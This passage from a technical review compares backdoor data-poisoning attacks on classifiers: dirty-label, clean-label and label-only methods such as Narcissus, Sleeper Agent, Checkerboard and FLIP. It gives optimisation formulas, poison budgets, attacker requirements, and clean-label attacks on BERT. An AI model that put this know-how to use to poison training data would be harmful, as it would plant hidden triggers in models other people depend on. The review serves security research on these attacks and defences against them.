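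Poisoning on that scale also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of the target class from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. A developer who compared accuracy class by class could notice the drop without knowing about the trigger. When Turner and colleagues used their own strengthened clean-label attacks to poison all 5,000 pictures in the target class, the model misclassified every ordinary picture of that class because it relied entirely on the trigger.

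Two attackers can succeed almost equally often at the same budget even when one needs far less poison than the other. On CIFAR-10, both attackers would probably exceed 90% success with 3,500 poisoned images each, but the dirty-label attacker could achieve most of that success with less than 1% as many. A comparison at 3,500 images alone would miss this difference and make label control look nearly worthless.

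### One count, several rates

The MIT figures are easy to misread because the percentages have different denominators. Turner and colleagues give the 75 mislabelled pictures as 0.15% of the whole training set, but the 1,250 correctly labelled ones as 25% of the target class. Dividing one percentage by the other gives about 167, although there were only about 17 times as many correctly labelled pictures. Turner and colleagues warn readers about the denominators, but anyone quoting the percentages elsewhere could easily leave the warning out.

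If a clean-label attacker only alters existing pictures in a set with $k$ classes of equal size, the target-class rate is $k$ times the global rate, and the global rate can't exceed $1/k$. The table applies this to an attacker with 50 poisoned pictures. The PubFig row uses the average class size.

| Training set | Pictures | In the target class | 50 pictures as a global rate | 50 pictures as a target-class rate | Highest possible global rate |
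|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| PubFig | 12,454 | about 150 | 0.4% | about 33% | about 1.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% |

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training set on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This was one in 200 bird pictures on CIFAR-10 and one in ten pictures of the target class, "bullfrog", on Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 bullfrog pictures for a clean-label attacker to alter, while an attacker who can relabel can also use the other 99,500 pictures. Experiments that poison 1% of Tiny-ImageNet with a single target class therefore can't include a clean-label attack that only alters existing pictures. Huang and colleagues could poison up to 50% because every class was a target.

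An attacker who can add new pictures isn't bound by this limit. However, they would need to add about 1,010 correctly labelled bullfrog pictures to make up 1% of Tiny-ImageNet, which would triple the size of the class. That might attract attention, because every other class has exactly 500 pictures.

A dirty-label attack also has a target-class rate. The 25 mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures are among 5,025 labelled "bird", again about 0.5%. A comparison can use the rate for the target class or for the whole training set, as long as it uses the same one for both attackers. Reporting the number of poisoned examples and both totals lets readers work out both rates.

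### Tabular data: 37 rows against 121

In tabular data, each example is a row of values, such as a loan application. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) used a simple trigger: they set one column to a value above its normal maximum by 10% of the column's range. Without any optimisation, their clean-label attack had a success rate above 90% in most of their experiments.

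Their clearest comparison uses CovType, a large forest-cover dataset with seven classes, and a neural network called TabNet. A successful dirty-label attack needed 37 poisoned rows, while the clean-label attack needed 121 for a comparable result, or about 3.3 times as many. The reported poisoning rates, 0.01% and nearly 2%, make the ratio look like 200 because the first is a share of the whole training set and the second is a share of the 6,075 rows in the target class. Pleiter and colleagues also say the clean-label attack needs three times the poisoning rate.

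The denominators may also fully explain another of their results. They report that the clean-label attack needed twice the poisoning rate on HIGGS and LOAN, which have two classes each. If they measured that rate within the target class, as they did for CovType, and the class holds about half the rows, then the clean-label attack needed about the same number of poisoned rows as the attack with label control.

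The small gap is less surprising given that the trigger is a value outside the column's normal range. No ordinary row contains such a value, so the model has an unusually strong and consistent signal to learn from. But a simple check for outliers would easily find the poisoned rows. Pleiter and colleagues also designed triggers from common values within the normal range, but they ran the clean-label attack only with out-of-range triggers. Their results therefore don't show how much less effective an attacker using in-range triggers would be without label control.

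The gap was larger for some models. On CovType, the clean-label attack failed to reach a satisfactory success rate against SAINT, another neural network for tables. Against XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, its success rate rose slowly to 83%, while the dirty-label attacks on CovType reached 100% at very low poisoning rates. The clean-label attack also failed against SAINT on SDSS, an astronomy dataset, but the dirty-label attack with a one-column trigger did poorly there too.

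### Text: the trigger's share of the document

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested whether the weakness that Turner and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 also appears elsewhere. They compared dirty-label and clean-label attacks with equal numbers of poisoned examples on images, text and speech, and ran 768 experiments on images alone.

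Koffas and colleagues' picture results broadly agree with those of Turner and colleagues. With 300 or more mislabelled pictures, the attack reached 100% success on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. With correct labels, the attack on Fashion-MNIST was weak and hardly improved between 300 and 850 pictures. It did much better on CIFAR-10, particularly with a large trigger. The largest trigger, 12 by 12 pixels, covered 14% of a CIFAR-10 picture. Koffas and colleagues think colour helped, because the trigger could carry information in three channels instead of one. They also suggest that clothing is easy to recognise without the trigger, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

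For text, Koffas and colleagues inserted between one and four trigger words. On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, the clean-label attack needed more poisoned articles than the dirty-label attack, and it did worst against a network that started with pretrained word representations. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews labelled positive or negative, the clean-label attack worked without poisoning a large part of the data. They attribute this to the content of the texts. Many words in a news article point to its topic, but only a few words in a long review may reveal whether the reviewer liked the film, so the trigger has fewer words to compete with.

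That explanation may not carry over to larger language models. Kirci and Gursoy tested clean-label attacks on BERT, a pretrained language model, with 2% of the training set poisoned. They did not run dirty-label versions, so their figures can't give the size of the gap, but their baseline, in which they chose the poisoned texts at random, shows how much plain clean-label attacks vary. BERT is the model in every row here:

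| Trigger | Success on SST2 (about 19 words per text) | Success on IMDB (about 234 words per text) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare nonsense words | 93.1% | 6.5% |
| A fixed sentence | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| Rewriting in Biblical style | 28.0% | 81.7% |
| Rewriting to a fixed sentence structure | 36.3% | 40.7% |

SST2 and IMDB both contain film reviews with positive or negative labels. At 2%, the attacker had about 140 poisoned texts in SST2 and 450 in IMDB, yet the inserted words did far worse on IMDB. One plausible reason is that a few extra words make up a large part of a 19-word text but almost none of a 234-word one. A change of style affects the whole text, however long it is, and had more success on the longer reviews.

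Across all the models, datasets and triggers tested, the random baseline had an average attack success rate of 42.2%. That average probably understates how well the attack works, because some training runs seem to have failed. One model, for example, had an attack success rate of exactly 0% and a clean accuracy of 49.9% on a two-class task, which suggests that it gave every text the same answer.

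### Speech and graphs

The clean-label attack did worst on speech. Koffas and colleagues used recordings of single spoken words, with a short high-pitched tone as the trigger. On the ten-word version of the dataset, 100 mislabelled recordings were enough for an almost perfect attack on one of their two networks. The clean-label attack failed on both networks even with 200 recordings.

In the version with 30 words, they poisoned up to 547 recordings. That is a small share of the training set, about 1.5%, but the average word has only around 1,240 training recordings, so the clean-label attacker had to add the tone to roughly 44% of an average class. The attack still failed, except that a longer tone slightly raised its success against one network.

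Koffas and colleagues also attacked models that classify graphs, which are sets of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule. Every attack changed labels, so the results don't measure how much label control helps. But a clean-label attacker might not be able to match the budgets they used. TRIANGLES, a dataset with ten equal classes, had 30,000 training graphs, and Koffas and colleagues poisoned 20% of them, or 6,000. The attacks succeeded between 86% and 99% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. The target class has only about 3,000 training graphs, so an attacker who could alter only correctly labelled examples could have poisoned only about half as many.

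## Experiments in which optimised clean-label attacks close the gap

Since 2019, researchers have developed several methods that strengthen backdoor attacks without changing any labels. Some make the content of a poisoned picture less useful to the model, and others use a trigger that the model can learn from very few examples. On CIFAR-10, two of these attacks have matched or beaten plain dirty-label attacks with about the same number of poisoned pictures, but they needed other advantages, such as a surrogate model, extra data or a stronger trigger at test time.

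### Pictures that are hard to recognise

Turner and colleagues tried to make correctly labelled pictures almost as hard to classify without the trigger as mislabelled ones. Their stronger method starts with a picture $x$ from the target class and searches nearby for a version $x'$ that a separately trained classifier can hardly recognise:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta_s;\,x',\,y)$$

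Here $y$ is the true label, $\theta_s$ are the parameters of the surrogate model, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change so that a person still sees a deer. The attacker then stamps the trigger on $x'$ and keeps the label. Attackers normally use such alterations, called adversarial perturbations, to fool a trained model, but here the alteration stops a model from relying on the deer during training.

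With 75 altered pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This was far better than the plain clean-label attack, but still worse than using 75 mislabelled pictures. A larger $\varepsilon$ gave better results but made the labels less plausible.

Turner and colleagues also checked whether the model relied on the trigger. During training, the loss on the poisoned pictures was similar to the loss on ordinary ones, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same pictures, the loss stayed high throughout, so the model was classifying the poisoned pictures mainly by the trigger.

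Making a picture harder to classify only helps the attack up to a point. A second method, which used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class, worked less well. Turner and colleagues suspected that the blended pictures were too blurry. If a picture has no clear features, the model can classify it using only a weak link between patch and label, and a weak link won't outweigh the features of a real truck at test time. They tested this by adding random noise to the pictures before stamping them. A little noise usually helped the attack, but a lot ruined it.

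*Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker can get part of this benefit without distorting any pictures, by choosing which ones to stamp, because some deer are already hard to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues ran every target-class picture through a publicly available pretrained network, measured its distance from its nearest neighbours in the network's internal features, and stamped the most isolated pictures. Their attacker supplies the data for one class and doesn't see the data for the others.

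Adding a simple patch to 250 CIFAR-10 pictures gave an attack success rate of 30.81% when the pictures were chosen at random and 90.01% with the best selection method. With the Blend overlay, the rate rose from 28.94% to 47.68%. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the dirty-label patch needed only 25 pictures to do about as well as the clean-label patch with the best selection method. The training set-ups differ, but this suggests that an attacker who only selects hard pictures still needs roughly ten times as many as one who can relabel.

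Selection helped much less on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. With 5% of the target class poisoned, it raised the patch's success rate only from 5.72% to 10.37%. One of Nguyen and colleagues' methods, which trains a surrogate on unrelated pictures with their original labels, did worse than random choice in several tests, although they describe the gains on GTSRB as consistent. With the overlay and the VGG19 network, this method lowered the success rate from 24.89% to 16.58%.

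### A stamped truck disguised as a deer

An attacker can also try to make the model learn from a deer picture what it would have learned from a mislabelled truck. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash did this in 2020 with an attack known as the hidden-trigger backdoor. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the attacker takes a stamped truck $T(s)$ and alters a deer $x$ until a network represents the two in nearly the same way:

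$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(T(s))\|^2$$

The function $\phi$ gives the network's internal features for a picture. A reviewer sees a correctly labelled deer with no patch, but in a model that computes similar features, the picture's features are close to those of a stamped truck. Training on the picture with the label "deer" moves the model's boundary so that this region counts as deer. At test time the attacker stamps the patch on a real truck.

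This depends on the victim's model having much the same features as the attacker's. According to Zeng and colleagues, the original experiments covered only victims who fine-tune a feature extractor that the attacker already knows. A network trained from scratch may learn quite different features, in which case the disguised deer would be just an image of a deer with slight noise.

Sleeper Agent, which Souri and colleagues published in 2022, is designed for victims who train from scratch. It matches gradients instead of features. The gradient of the loss determines how the weights change in the next training step. The attacker alters several deer pictures $x_i'$ so that, on a surrogate model with parameters $\theta$, the two gradients

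$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x_i',\,\text{deer}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,T(s),\,\text{deer})$$

point in the same direction. A training step on the altered deer then changes the surrogate much as a step on a mislabelled, stamped truck would. The match is exact at best for the surrogate's weights, and the victim's weights take their own path through training, so it is plausible that the attacker needs many such pictures to produce a lasting effect.

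Both of these hidden-trigger attacks need data from outside the target class and work for one source class at a time. Zeng and colleagues ran them with 25 CIFAR-10 pictures. On test pictures from the source class, the attack by Saha and colleagues succeeded 4.87% of the time and Sleeper Agent 6.00%. On PubFig, with three pictures, both success rates were zero.

### Triggers that a model learns easily

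In the attacks above, the trigger is an arbitrary pattern that has nothing to do with deer. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why they need so much poison. Their own attack, Narcissus, optimises the trigger $\delta$ so that adding it to target-class pictures makes a surrogate model more confident in the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x\,\in\,D_t}\mathcal{L}(\theta_s;\,x+\delta,\,t)$$

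The set $D_t$ contains the attacker's examples of the target class, and a limit on $\delta$ keeps the pattern faint. The resulting pattern covers the whole picture and concentrates features typical of deer. The victim's model has probably already learned from ordinary deer images to respond to something like it, so a few poisoned examples only have to strengthen that response.

Narcissus lowers the loss on each poisoned picture, whereas Turner and colleagues raised it. Narcissus also seems to break one of the conditions in Yu and colleagues' bound for clean-label attacks, that adding the trigger to a picture of a deer must make a clean model doubt that it shows a deer. Those conditions aren't necessary for an attack to succeed, so anyone who uses them to judge whether a trigger is dangerous would miss this one.

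Narcissus reached an attack success rate of 97.36% on CIFAR-10 with 25 pictures of birds, about nine percentage points above the better of the plain dirty-label attacks. The difference was much larger on the datasets where those attacks had mostly failed. Narcissus reached 99.89% on PubFig with three photographs and 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet with 50. Zeng and colleagues think PubFig was easy because faces vary little and the pictures are large, which leaves more room for a distinctive pattern.

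The attacker doesn't need the victim's data from other classes. Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on a dataset that shared no classes with the victim's, then adjusted it briefly on the target class. Without that adjustment, the attack still succeeded 85.88% of the time on CIFAR-10. The surrogate didn't need the victim's architecture either. Across nine pairings of three network designs, success ranged from 82.05% to 100%.

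Narcissus gains an advantage over the plain attacks by making the trigger about three times as strong at test time as in training. Zeng and colleagues justify this by arguing that people check test inputs less carefully than training data. Even then, the largest change to any pixel was slightly smaller than in the dirty-label Blend overlay, so a stronger trigger alone can't explain why Narcissus beat it.

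Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, dispensed with the surrogate and derived a trigger on paper. They looked for a faint pattern $\delta$ that stands out as much as possible from the ways in which photographs normally differ. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of natural images, which records how pixel values vary together, their measure of standing out is proportional to

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

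This is large when $\delta$ points in a direction along which photographs vary little. Wang and colleagues' earlier risk bound for dirty-label attacks also favoured this kind of trigger.

The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. For a brightness pattern with value $g_i$ at pixel $i$, limited to between $-1$ and $1$, the quantity to maximise becomes

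$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ positive. Each term is as large as it can be when every pixel is at one extreme and its neighbours above, below and to each side are at the other. The only patterns that achieve this are a checkerboard of single pixels and its reverse, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and no extra strength at test time, the checkerboard reached 95.72%. With one poisoned picture, it reached 74.41%. The average over all ten possible target classes was 93.04%, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a favourable target. Producing the poisoned pictures took less than a tenth of a second.

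The derivation doesn't cover how networks learn, and one of Yang and colleagues' own tests shows that the measure can't predict success by itself. They computed a pattern from the real covariance of CIFAR-10 and allowed red, green and blue to vary separately. This extra freedom should have helped the pattern score well on the measure, but only 10.23% of attacks succeeded. When they made the three colours change together, so that only brightness varied, success rose to 93.48%. The success rate was 0.64% for random noise of the same strength and 33.93% for a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide. Restricting the pattern to brightness and making it very fine therefore seem to matter as much as the general principle.

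The attack was weaker on transformers. Against a small vision transformer, 20 pictures gave 35.77% and 100 pictures gave 53.58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers learn both the classes and the trigger less well because they need more data than CIFAR-10 offers.

On IN-100, a set of larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the checkerboard reached 83.76% success with 520 poisoned pictures. Those pictures made up 40% of the target class, though Yang and colleagues describe this as a global poisoning rate of 0.4%. With 460 pictures, success was 59.23%. Someone who supplies only a small part of a class couldn't carry out this version of the attack.

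### What replaces label control

A basic dirty-label attacker needs a trigger, a few pictures from any class and the ability to relabel them. The table lists what each clean-label attacker needs instead.

| Attack | Model | Data | Computation | Change to training pictures | Trigger at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent (2019) | Surrogate classifier or image generator | All classes, or a similar dataset | Optimises each poisoned picture | Distortion of the content, plus a trigger | Same trigger, or a more visible one |
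| Hidden-trigger (2020) | Feature extractor close to the victim's | Source and target classes, and ideally all classes for the extractor | Optimises each poisoned picture | Faint distortion, no trigger | Fully visible patch, for one source class |
| Sleeper Agent (2022) | One or more surrogates | All classes | Optimises poisoned pictures against a surrogate | Faint distortion, no trigger | Fully visible patch, for one source class |
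| Narcissus (2022) | Surrogate | Target class and related public pictures | Trains a surrogate and optimises one trigger | Faint trigger | About three times as strong |
| Choice of hard examples (2025) | Public pretrained model, or a surrogate | A pool of target-class pictures to choose from | Little with a pretrained model | Only the chosen trigger | Same trigger |
| Checkerboard (2026) | None | Only the target-class pictures to be altered | Under 0.1 seconds | Faint trigger | Same trigger, or a stronger one |

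Computation is a modest obstacle for an attacker with a single graphics card. Yang and colleagues found that preparing the poison on one card generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes to 28 hours, for the label-consistent attack, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus.

The data requirement probably excludes more attackers. An ordinary contributor who sends their own photographs to a face-recognition project has pictures of one class and may not know what the other classes are. That person couldn't prepare a standard hidden-trigger or Sleeper Agent attack, but could use one of the later methods, such as Narcissus, selecting hard examples or applying a checkerboard.

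A stronger trigger at test time can partly make up for a fainter one in training. When Turner and colleagues made their patch much fainter in the training pictures, the attack stopped working with 75 of them but still worked with 300. Using the fully visible patch at test time raised almost every success rate that had been above 20% to about 100%. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they cut the checkerboard's strength in training to well under half its usual level. The success rate was 37.47% with the same faint trigger at test time and 95.92% with the usual one.

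An attacker can make this trade only if nobody limits or inspects what the deployed model receives. Someone who uploads a digital file can make the trigger as strong as they like, but may not be able to if their pictures pass through a moderator or through a camera they don't control.

The checkerboard requires almost nothing listed in the table, but it is vulnerable to simple image processing. Yang and colleagues found that strong blurring reduced its success rate to nearly zero on CIFAR-10. They restored it to between 51% and 71% by using a coarser checkerboard and poisoning 100 pictures instead of 20. An attacker who expects blurring therefore needs to poison more pictures, which a comparison of success rates at 20 pictures doesn't account for.

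### The same attack can score 1% or 90%

Zeng and colleagues measured 4.87% and 6.00% for the two hidden-trigger attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, far below the rate those attacks were built for. They note that earlier work mostly used rates between 5% and 20%. Saha and colleagues and Souri and colleagues both reported success in their own settings, with more poison.

Yang and colleagues ran many of the same attacks on CIFAR-10 in two tests. In the first, each attack used 20 pictures, the same tight limit on pixel changes and no extra strength at test time. In the second, each attack used 500 pictures and the settings from its own paper.

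| Attack | Success with 20 pictures | Success with 500 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| Sleeper Agent (source class only) | 0.70% | 61.3% |
| Narcissus | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Attack based on Yu and colleagues' bound | 10.18% | 93.1% |
| Fixed pattern of smooth stripes (2019) | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 100% |

The most useful warning here comes from the stripes, a fixed pattern that nobody optimised. They look worthless with 20 pictures, but with 500, or 10% of the target class, they work more than nine times in ten. A developer who read only the first column might wrongly conclude that simple clean-label attacks are harmless.

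The figures for Narcissus are hard to reconcile. Zeng and colleagues reported 97.36% with 25 pictures, but Nguyen and colleagues got 56.16% from the unmodified attack with the same number. They got 89.65% when they applied its trigger to hard pictures and 13.06% when they applied it to easy ones. Yang and colleagues' 0.53% is easier to explain, because they allowed a smaller pixel change and didn't strengthen the trigger at test time. But they got only 50.1% with the attack's published settings and 20 times as many pictures as Zeng and colleagues used.

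The choice of target class may explain some of this. Zeng and colleagues targeted birds, while Yang and colleagues normally targeted airplanes, the first class in CIFAR-10. Picture choice also had a large effect in Nguyen and colleagues' test, so a random set of 25 pictures could happen to work unusually well or badly. Zeng and colleagues averaged three runs, which isn't many for an attack this sensitive to picture choice. I would treat 97.36% as evidence of what Narcissus can do in a favourable case and expect less elsewhere.

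Results for other attacks also vary between laboratories. Nguyen and colleagues put the stripe pattern on 500 randomly chosen pictures from the first CIFAR-10 class and measured 60.54%, while Yang and colleagues measured 92.5% on the same type of network. Zeng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each found that their own new attack beat every comparable rival, as one would expect, since inventors know their own method best.

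A trigger optimised to look like the target class might fool even an unpoisoned model, in which case the attack wouldn't need poisoned training data. Zeng and colleagues report a single success rate of 0.44% for the clean CIFAR-10 model but don't make clear which trigger it refers to. Yang and colleagues tested their checkerboard trigger on clean models and found a success rate of at most 5.20%, so most of its success on poisoned models must come from the poison. Testing on a clean model takes little effort and makes any result for an optimised trigger easier to interpret.

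Some developers enlarge small datasets with pictures from an image generator. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that existing clean-label triggers were much less effective when added to generated pictures. They designed a trigger that alters the generator's internal representation while it produces the picture, and report that this raised the attack success rate by 46.43% on average. Their attacker needs a surrogate model with the victim's architecture, the original training data and control of the generator, which is much more than most of the attackers in the table have.

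Xiang and colleagues use Yu and colleagues' bound to explain the loss of strength. The bound favours triggers that make a clean model less confident in recognising a target-class picture, so they measured this confidence after adding the trigger. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, average confidence was 0.33 for natural pictures and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits the explanation. On a dataset of pets, the averages were 0.29 and 0.30 respectively, a difference that seems too small to explain much.

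### Optimised against optimised

Researchers still often describe clean-label attacks as weaker than attacks that change labels. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that clean-label attacks require significantly more poisoned data, and Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that label consistency has a drawback. The *HalluProbe* paper, which presents a method for detecting backdoors in models that combine images and text, focuses on attacks that change labels and covers clean-label ones only in an appendix.

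The matched experiments with plain triggers generally support this view, but it does not hold for all clean-label attacks. Narcissus beat the plain dirty-label attacks on all three datasets in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

That result doesn't mean that label control is useless, because the comparison changes the trigger as well as the labels. Narcissus has an optimised trigger, while the dirty-label attacks it beat use a patch and an overlay that nobody adapted to the data. A fair test would try each kind of trigger with each kind of label. On CIFAR-10 with 25 pictures, Zeng and colleagues tested plain triggers with both true and false labels, but the Narcissus trigger only with true ones.

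Their closest test compared a different pair of triggers, a smoother version of Narcissus that they made and the optimised Smooth trigger, with the same smoothness constraint and 400 poisoned CIFAR-10 images for each. The clean-label version of Narcissus succeeded 90.30% of the time, and the dirty-label version of Smooth succeeded 90.13% of the time.

This is the best direct evidence that an optimised clean-label attack can equal an optimised dirty-label one, but the results cover only one budget on one dataset, averaged over three runs. The smoother Narcissus also reduced clean accuracy slightly more, to 93.16% compared with 95.10% for Smooth. Zeng and colleagues didn't report smaller budgets for this pair, so Smooth may have needed far fewer than 400 mislabelled pictures.

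Yang and colleagues compared the checkerboard only with other clean-label attacks, so their main results can't show what false labels would add to it. An attacker who controls the labels can leave them correct, so the best attack with label control must be at least as effective as the best attack without it. With 20 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, the checkerboard already succeeds 95.72% of the time, so false labels could add at most about four percentage points. They could add more with a single poisoned picture, where success was 74.41%, and against the small vision transformer, where success with 20 pictures was 35.77%. Running the checkerboard with false labels in those two settings would be an easy way to measure how much label control helps an attacker who already has a good trigger.

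## Experiments in which the attacker changes only labels

In several experiments since 2023, researchers have planted backdoors using false labels alone, without altering any pictures. This had seemed difficult because no training picture shows the trigger, and researchers generally believed that a backdoor required changes to the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attacks needed from about 50 to a few thousand false labels, depending mostly on whether the attacker could also design the trigger.

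### Flipping labels without planting a backdoor

Ordinary label flipping needs no special technique. If annotators label enough trucks "deer", the model will classify trucks as deer. This includes unmodified trucks, so a test on clean data can reveal the damage. A label-only backdoor has to leave the model's predictions for most ordinary trucks unchanged and take effect only when the trigger appears.

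The attack success rate alone can't show whether a model responds to the trigger or just misclassifies trucks, because a model that classifies every truck as a deer will also classify every truck with the trigger as a deer. Jha and colleagues published enough figures to tell the two apart. As a baseline, they relabelled randomly chosen CIFAR-10 trucks as deer, then added the trigger, a faint striped pattern, to test pictures of trucks and counted how many the model classified as deer. They ran the same test with FLIP, their own attack, which uses optimisation to choose which labels to change.

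Trucks make up a tenth of the test set. If all the lost clean accuracy falls on trucks, each percentage point lost means the model misclassifies another 10% of trucks without the trigger. The table's estimates of the damage to these trucks are based on this calculation.

| Labels changed | Random flips: ordinary trucks lost (estimate) | Random flips: striped trucks called deer | FLIP: ordinary trucks lost (estimate) | FLIP: striped trucks called deer |
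|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 7.7% | 7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 16.2% | 17% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 23% | 23.0% | 25% | 99.8% |
| 2,500 | 47% | 42.9% | – | – |
| 5,000 | 94% | 94.9% | – | – |

With random flips, the model misclassified striped trucks about as often as ordinary ones, so the stripes apparently had no effect. Label flipping alone explains even the 94.9% in the last row, where Jha and colleagues relabelled every truck in the training set and clean accuracy fell by more than nine points. With FLIP, the model misclassified ordinary trucks about as often as it did with random flips at the same budget, but it misclassified striped trucks far more often.

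### How FLIP teaches a trigger that no picture shows

A label-only backdoor is impossible in the earlier two-feature model. Every untouched picture has $t = 0$, so no label can change the trigger's weight. A deep network computes features from all the pixels instead of receiving the trigger as a separate input. A striped pattern presumably activates some features that ordinary pictures also activate in varying degrees. By mislabeling the right pictures, an attacker can then train the network to treat those features as evidence for "deer".

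FLIP finds those pictures in three steps. The attacker first trains a reference model on conventional poison, which here means pictures of trucks that contain the trigger and are labeled "deer", and saves the model's weights at several points during training.

In the second step, the attacker looks for labels that make clean pictures change a model in the same way as the conventional poison. Let $\theta$ be one set of saved weights. A training step on a batch that includes stamped trucks moves the weights to $\theta'$. The attacker then starts again from $\theta$, replaces the stamped trucks with clean ones, gives the batch new candidate labels, and takes another step, which leads to $\varphi'$. The attacker adjusts the candidate labels to reduce

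$$\frac{\|\theta' - \varphi'\|^2}{\|\theta' - \theta\|^2}$$

The numerator measures how far apart the two steps end, and the denominator prevents large early steps from dominating. If the attacker could reduce this ratio to zero at every step, training on clean pictures would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, so the two models diverge. Sleeper Agent, one of the hidden-trigger attacks, also imitates the effect of a stamped truck on training, but by altering pixels.

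The candidate labels are "soft", meaning each spreads probability over all the classes. An annotator usually has to give a single answer, so in the third step the attacker ranks the pictures by how heavily their soft labels are weighted toward a wrong class over the right one. The attacker then flips labels from the top of the ranking down until the budget runs out.

Comparing raw pixels doesn't reveal which trucks resemble the trigger in a way that helps the attack. Jha and colleagues also tried relabelling the trucks whose pixel values best matched the stripes. With 1,000 labels, the attack succeeded 17.9% of the time, barely better than with random choice.

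FLIP failed with a trigger that changed only three pixels. Its success rate was 21.2% with 1,000 changed labels and 29.9% with 1,500, no more than would be expected from ordinary label flipping given the loss of clean accuracy. Such a small trigger may share too few features with unaltered images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that earlier label-only attacks failed on handwritten digits because combinations of such plain grey images can't imitate a striped trigger.

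### What the attacker has to know

In the best-known FLIP result, changing 2% of CIFAR-10 labels produced a success rate of 99.4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.7 according to its results table. In that test the attacker knew the victim's training pictures and network design, and attacked only trucks. The next table shows how the success rate changed under other conditions. Unless otherwise noted, the trigger is the striped pattern, the attack is on trucks, and both attacker and victim use ResNet-32, a small image classifier.

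| Condition | Success, 500 labels | Success, 1,000 labels | Success, 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| A patch in each corner instead of stripes | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Attack on every class except deer | 58.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| Victim uses the larger ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 86.9% | 98.0% |
| Victim adapts a pretrained vision transformer | 14.5% | 31.1% | 40.2% |
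| Attacker sees 80% of the training pictures | 80.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| Attacker sees 40% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Attacker sees 20% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% |

The row covering every class most closely matches the attack success rate used elsewhere for backdoors, so 88.9% is fairer than 99.4% for comparisons with other attacks.

The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker didn't know the victim's network, provided both used ordinary image classifiers. Labels designed on ResNet-32 worked slightly better against ResNet-18 than labels designed on ResNet-18, which had a success rate of 81.2% with 1,000 flips. VGG-19, an older and much larger design, was harder to attack. The success rate with 1,000 flips was 48.0% even when the attacker also used VGG-19. The pretrained transformer was the most resistant. In that test the victim trained only the final layer, so the false labels couldn't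 change the features computed by the earlier layers.

The attacker's knowledge of the training images mattered more. An attacker who saw a fifth of the training set did no better than random flipping, so the attack would not work for an annotator who labels only a small batch. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since Jha and colleagues estimate that the attack takes just under an hour on one graphics card.

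On Tiny-ImageNet, FLIP was used to make a model classify images of tarantulas as alligators when they contained the trigger. The attack success rate was 56.0% with 500 flipped labels, which equals the number of tarantulas in the training set, and only 57.0% with 1,500. Tarantulas make up 0.5% of the test set, so a model could misclassify all of them even without the trigger and its overall clean accuracy would barely change. Clean accuracy therefore can't show how much of the 56.0% depended on the trigger.

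Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic about FLIP, which they describe as highly sensitive to the victim's network. They also report that every earlier label-only attack they tested failed on Tiny-ImageNet and on the GTSRB traffic signs. Part of the disagreement is probably because they attacked all classes at once, whereas Jha and colleagues mostly attacked one. The two groups agree about how FLIP performs with limited access to the training data. When Xu and colleagues gave it 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, its success rate was 20.4%.

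### A replication in October 2026

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained new models on the truck-to-deer labels that Jha and colleagues had released. With 1,500 false labels and the striped trigger, the average success rate over three runs was 99.73%, compared with the published 99.8%. Clean accuracy was 89.47%, compared with the published 89.87%.

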